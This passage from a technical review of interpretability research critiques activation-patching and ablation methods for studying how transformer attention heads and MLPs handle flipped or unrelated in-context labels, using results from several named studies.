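where the weights *A*ᵢⱼ depend on the query vector at *i* and the keys *k*ⱼ at position *i* and all earlier positions. The query vector is the same in both runs, because the residual stream at *i* is the same. So are the keys and values at other positions outside *S*. The patch supplies the keys and values inside *S*. The head therefore produces exactly what it would have produced on the exchanged prompt. The MLP works on each position separately, so its output is the same too. The vectors that enter the second layer then also agree outside *S*, and the argument repeats up to the last layer. Since the final position is outside *S*, its logits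 must be those of the exchanged prompt.

Complete recovery here does not depend on what the model has learned or on whether the positions in *S* matter for the task, so it shows only that the patching code works. The informative experiments are restricted ones, such as copying only the values, copying a limited range of layers, or changing a sentence and then patching the label after it, whose token has not changed.

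Patching all 16 layers of Llama-3.2-1B is similarly guaranteed to give 100% recovery, although Liu cites this result as confirmation that the layers are causally sufficient. The guarantee also affects how to judge patches that cover many layers, because recovery must reach 100% by the time a patch includes every layer. Liu reports 89.2% recovery for the best five of Llama's 16 layers, which would be more informative next to the average for random sets of five. Liu gives that kind of baseline for Pythia-1B, but not for Llama.

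Researchers also need to track which labels and grouping each matched prompt uses. In a later test, Gao and Gao kept only a chosen set of heads at the final position and replaced the output of all the others with activity from another prompt. They first used the next prompt in the file. For natural labels, that prompt often had the same sentences with the labels swapped, so the replacement introduced the opposite rule. For unrelated labels, it had the same sentences and grouping but a different pair of label words, which could help the model reach the right answer. After they switched to prompts with the same pair of labels, the result for 79 heads in Qwen3-4B fell from 0.49 nats above the intact model's margin to 0.28 nats below it.

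## Removing parts of the model instead of replacing their activity

A patch gives a component the activity it had on another prompt. An ablation should show what the model does without the component, but later layers still need a vector in place of its output, so the researcher has to choose one. There are three common choices.

| Ablation | Replacement for the component's output | What remains |
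|---|---|---|
| Zero | A vector of zeros | Nothing |
| Mean | Its average output over a set of prompts | Whatever it does on all of those prompts |
| Resampled | Its output on another prompt, drawn at random | A realistic output, but for the wrong prompt |

If the component normally writes *a* and the replacement is *r*, its direct contribution to the margin changes by

(*w*_T − *w*_F) · (*r* − *a*),

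leaving aside the final normalization. The effect therefore depends on *r* as much as on the component. Suppose that after eight "cat" labels a head adds 3 logits to "cat", whatever the query describes. Zeroing the head removes all three. Replacing its output with the average over other prompts with eight "cat" labels removes nothing, because that average contains the same push. An average over balanced prompts, where the head favours "cat" on some and "dog" on others, would remove nearly all of it.

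Gao and Gao found that a badly chosen average can make an ablation useless. They kept 67 named heads in Qwen3-4B and replaced the output of all the others at the final position with averages taken from ordinary text. The margin for rare-word labels fell from 1.13 nats to −0.79, compared with −0.83 when they kept a random set of the same size and −0.82 when they kept no heads. These averages were 2.5 times further from the heads' normal outputs than averages over the study's own prompts, and the resulting damage hid any difference between the sets. Resampling instead takes the replacement output from another prompt, which has the other answer half the time, so a head that carries evidence about the answer often supplies evidence for the wrong one. With natural labels, this made the results 0.5 to 0.9 nats worse than mean ablation did.

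### Damage from removing a constant

Heimersheim and Nanda consider mean ablation slightly more principled than zeroing, since an activation of zero has no special meaning for a model. In an invented example of how zeroing can go wrong, a head writes 5 units in the same direction on every prompt. A later neuron receives this constant plus a signal *x*, which is +3 when the demonstrations imply "positive" and −3 when they imply "negative". The neuron outputs max(0, *x* + 5), and the rest of the model subtracts 5, so the margin of "positive" over "negative" is normally *x*.

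| Review and labels | Margin, intact model | Margin, head zeroed | Margin, head at its average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive review, correct labels | +3 | −2 | +3 |
| Negative review, correct labels | −3 | −5 | −3 |
| Positive review, flipped labels | −3 | −5 | −3 |
| Negative review, flipped labels | +3 | −2 | +3 |

Zeroing the head makes the model answer "negative" to every prompt. Accuracy falls from 100% to 50% under correct labels and rises from 0% to 50% under flipped ones, so the gap between the two conditions disappears. A researcher who looked only at the gap would conclude that the head causes the override, even though the head's output is the same on every prompt and so carries no information about reviews or labels.

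Calibrated accuracy would stay at 100% and 0% here, because the margins of −2 and −5 still separate the two classes. But if the neuron had a higher threshold, it might output zero in all four cases, and calibration could not recover the lost signal.

### Late heads and late MLPs

Halawi and colleagues zeroed all the attention heads in the later layers but kept the MLPs, and then did the reverse. The table gives average calibrated accuracy over fourteen datasets, with standard errors of about 1.5 points.

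| Model, layers affected | Flipped labels: intact | Heads zeroed | MLPs zeroed | Correct labels: intact | Heads zeroed | MLPs zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, after 16 | 37.4% | 47.6% | 38.0% | 65.5% | 64.5% | 65.8% |
| GPT2-XL, after 30 | 42.0% | 46.1% | 42.9% | 54.2% | 54.1% | 52.5% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B, after 32 | 45.2% | 44.4% | 44.8% | 61.7% | 60.9% | 56.8% |

In GPT-J, zeroing the late attention heads raises accuracy by ten points under flipped labels and lowers it by only one point under correct labels. Zeroing the late MLPs has almost no effect. Late attention is therefore responsible for much of the harm, though 17 points of the original 28-point gap between correct and flipped labels remain. The pattern in GPT2-XL is the same but weaker.

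In GPT-NeoX, zeroing the late heads does not help, but this may be due to the choice of layers. When decoded with the logit lens, the gap at layer 32 is already 16 points, about as wide as at the output, so the heads above that layer had little to add to it. An ablation that started at an earlier layer would be a fairer test.

The MLP result for GPT-NeoX resembles the invented example. Zeroing the late MLPs narrows the gap from 16.5 points to 12, a 27% reduction, but accuracy under flipped labels does not improve. The gap narrows only because accuracy under correct labels drops by five points.

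### Why zeroing whole layers cannot confirm the lens

Halawi and colleagues also report that accuracy under flipped labels improves when they zero every component after a given layer. Zeroing those components gives exactly the logit lens reading at that layer, because the lens already leaves out everything they add. The improvement and the high lens accuracy at that layer are therefore the same measurement, and any bias in the lens affects both.

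Zeroing only the attention heads after layer 16 is a separate test in which the late MLPs still run and the answer comes from the last layer. No further information can reach the final position after layer 16, so the information that raises GPT-J's accuracy to 47.6% must already be there, in a form that the model's own MLPs and output matrix can use. The lens gives 47.7% at the same depth. This agreement supports the lens result in GPT-J, although zeroing the heads gives the MLPs inputs they would never normally receive.

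### Five heads in GPT-J

In a narrower test, Halawi and colleagues zeroed only the five false induction heads they had selected on the toy task, about 1% of GPT-J's heads. The accuracy gap between correct and flipped labels shrank by 38.9% on average, and accuracy under correct labels fell by 1.3 points. For a gap of 28 points, this reduction is about 11 points, so most of it must come from higher accuracy under flipped labels.

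Zeroing all the late heads closes 40% of GPT-J's average gap, so these five heads might account for nearly everything that late attention contributes. The comparison is rough, because the 38.9% for the five heads is an average of percentages across datasets. On the toy task, zeroing 15, 35 or 75 heads helped more than zeroing five.

With fully flipped labels, the gap shrank by about 32% on two topic tasks, AG News and DBPedia, and on sentences from financial news. As a control, Halawi and colleagues zeroed five random heads, which widened the gap by 1% on DBPedia but narrowed it by 23% on MRPC, a paraphrase task. A reduction of a quarter on a single dataset is therefore weak evidence that a set of heads is special.

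The spread is much wider with weaker kinds of misleading labels. Negative numbers mean that the gap grew.

| Reduction in the accuracy gap | Poem sentiment | Ethos (hate speech) | MRPC | AG News | Average of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the labels flipped, chosen heads | 66% | −5% | 8% | 47% | 15% |
| Half the labels flipped, random heads | 17% | 7% | −38% | 9% | −17% |
| Random labels, chosen heads | 39% | −1% | 116% | 34% | 31% |
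| Random labels, random heads | −17% | −2% | 47% | 6% | −19% |

The original gaps are only about half as large in these conditions, which makes percentages unstable. Zeroing the chosen heads worked clearly better than zeroing the random ones on poems and AG News but not on Ethos. On SICK, an inference task, zeroing the chosen heads widened the gap by 20% when half the labels were flipped, more than zeroing the random heads did. The averages for the random heads are also misleading, because zeroing them more than tripled the gap on one dataset. Without that dataset, both averages would be close to zero.

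Halawi and colleagues warn that zeroing a head may push the model into states it never normally enters, and they suggest that future work replace the head's output with its average instead. General damage from zeroing would probably also lower accuracy under correct labels. That accuracy barely changed, so the five heads probably contribute to the override in GPT-J. Calibrated accuracy can't show whether the model also became less likely to answer with a label at all.

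### Liu's two sets of heads

Liu's results for Pythia-1B with eight "cat" labels seem to conflict. Copying the activity of four heads from a balanced-label run restores most of the probability of "dog", but zeroing the heads picked by direct logit attribution leaves that probability near zero and lowers accuracy under balanced labels. Liu concludes that the heads are sufficient but not necessary, and discusses the two experiments as if they involved the same four heads.

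Attribution picked head 5 in layer 10 and head 2 in layer 11, which directly favour "cat" over "dog" by 0.80 and 0.75 logits. Only the first is among the four patched heads. The other three are head 0 in layer 8, head 2 in layer 7 and head 4 in layer 10. The head in layer 11 is not among the best eight in the patching experiment. So the results do not show what would happen if Liu zeroed the four patched heads.

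The two methods can rank heads differently because attribution counts only a head's direct contribution to the label words. A head in layer 7 may matter mainly because later heads use its output. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) compared attribution with patching in two reward models, which score a response instead of predicting the next word. Over about 695 pairs of responses per model, the components with the largest direct contributions did not have the largest patching effects, and the average rank correlations were −0.26 and −0.03. This is only an analogy for Pythia-1B, where both methods ranked the same head first.

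The replacements differ as well. Unlike a patch from the balanced run, zeroing cannot add support for "dog".

### Redundancy, compensation or general label promotion

Zeroing two heads that favour "cat" may not have helped "dog" because other heads also write "cat" and, if their behaviour doesn't change, keep it ahead. But even with this redundancy, "dog" should gain something. Its average probability under homogeneous labels was 4.8% in Liu's main patching experiment. If zeroing reduced the lead of "cat" by 1.55 logits and nothing else changed, "dog" would rise to about 19%, which is too high to call near zero.

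Compensation by other heads would explain a smaller rise. Heimersheim and Nanda describe "backup" heads in GPT-2 small, on the sentences about John and Mary. When researchers ablate a head that normally copies the right name, other heads that usually do little start copying it instead, which is called self-repair or the Hydra effect. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup heads restored about 70% of the lost logits. If the same share were restored after ablating Liu's two heads, the net loss would be about 0.47 logits and the probability of "dog" would be about 7%. This estimate fits Liu's result, but the 70% comes from other experiments, and Liu describes the result only in words.

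A researcher could distinguish redundancy from compensation by recording what every other head writes before and after the ablation. Those outputs stay the same under redundancy, whereas some of them move towards "cat" under compensation. The measurement should use a fixed scale for the final normalization, because removing an output changes the length of the vector.

Liu also suggests that the zeroed heads promote labels in general, misleading or not. The loss of accuracy under balanced labels supports this, but the invented example shows that zeroing can cause such a loss for unrelated reasons. Mean ablation and a comparison with random heads from the same layers would help distinguish these explanations.

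If the heads promote labels in general, the probability of "dog" is the wrong measure for this ablation. A model that no longer uses the demonstrated labels could rank "dog" above "cat" and still give "dog" almost no probability, as happens on the four-animal task without demonstrations. This is unlikely after removing only two heads, but ruling it out requires measuring the margin between the two words.

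The damage to the balanced control makes general label promotion the best supported of the three explanations. Compensation could well be occurring too, but Liu's experiments do not measure it.

### Groups of heads against random groups

Gao and Gao used mean ablation and compared each group of heads with the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers. They selected the heads on one set of prompts and tested them on another. These results are for unrelated labels and twelve demonstrations.

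| Heads removed together | Change in margin, in nats | Change with random heads |
|---|---|---|
| 20 readers, Qwen3-4B | −0.74 | +0.02 |
| 24 brakes, Qwen3-4B | +1.39 | +0.22 |
| 20 readers, Llama-3.2-3B | −0.56 | 0.00 |
| 24 brakes, Llama-3.2-3B | +1.90 | +0.12 |

Removing the brakes nearly tripled Qwen's margin in favour of the right label, but it also made the model's answers lean towards whichever label came last.

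Testing heads one at a time would have missed most of this effect. Gao and Gao removed each of 288 heads in Llama separately, and none changed the margin by more than 0.12 nats. But removing the 24 top-ranked brake heads together changed it by 1.90 nats.

The writer heads did worse on the same kind of test, where removing six named writers had no more effect than removing six random heads from the same layers. In the patching experiments, no writer accounted for more than 5% of the effect of changing a sentence's class, while the top twenty together accounted for 64% to 92%. If the effects add, six writers would account for 30% at most. The null result therefore doesn't rule out a larger population of writers, but it gives no reason to single out these six.

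The effects of removing heads one at a time do not always add up to the effect of removing them together. When Gao and Gao removed all the unnamed heads in layers 22 and 23 of Qwen at once, the margin for rare-word labels fell by 0.36 nats, but the individual effects summed to −0.01. Removing some of these heads helped when done alone but not once the others were gone.

The twenty readers are also not interchangeable. Removing seventeen of them lowered the margin by 0.89 nats. Multiplying the output of the remaining three by four brought the margin back only to 0.46 nats below normal, and multiplying by eight lowered it again.

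Ablating a head to study one function also removes everything else the head does. In SmolLM3-3B, removing the sixteen heads that detect repeated labels weakened the repetition signal, as Gao and Gao expected, but raised the margin by 0.90 nats instead of lowering it. They attribute this to other information that the same heads carry.

### Removing the influence of word meaning

Two of Gao and Gao's ablations are more relevant to override. Removing the MLPs outside a named late group reduced the margin by 3.8 nats with natural labels and 1.1 with unrelated ones, which they take as evidence that word meaning acts partly through those MLPs. But the natural-label margin was much larger to begin with. If the figures are for Qwen3-4B, whose intact margins were 5.40 and 1.62 nats, the margin fell by about 70% in both cases, a pattern that general damage to the model could produce.

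The other result is harder to explain as damage. In the instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B, removing the unnamed heads in layers 16 to 27 raised the word-meaning part of the margin by 4.93 nats and lowered the part that follows the demonstrations by only 0.27. Damage would normally weaken both parts, and a change in the scale of the final normalization would move both in the same direction. Under flipped labels, the margin in favour of the demonstrated label would go from +0.55 to −4.65 nats, so the model would go back to following word meaning. Something in those layers evidently suppresses the word-meaning part, but the group contains at least 195 heads, too many to identify a specific mechanism.
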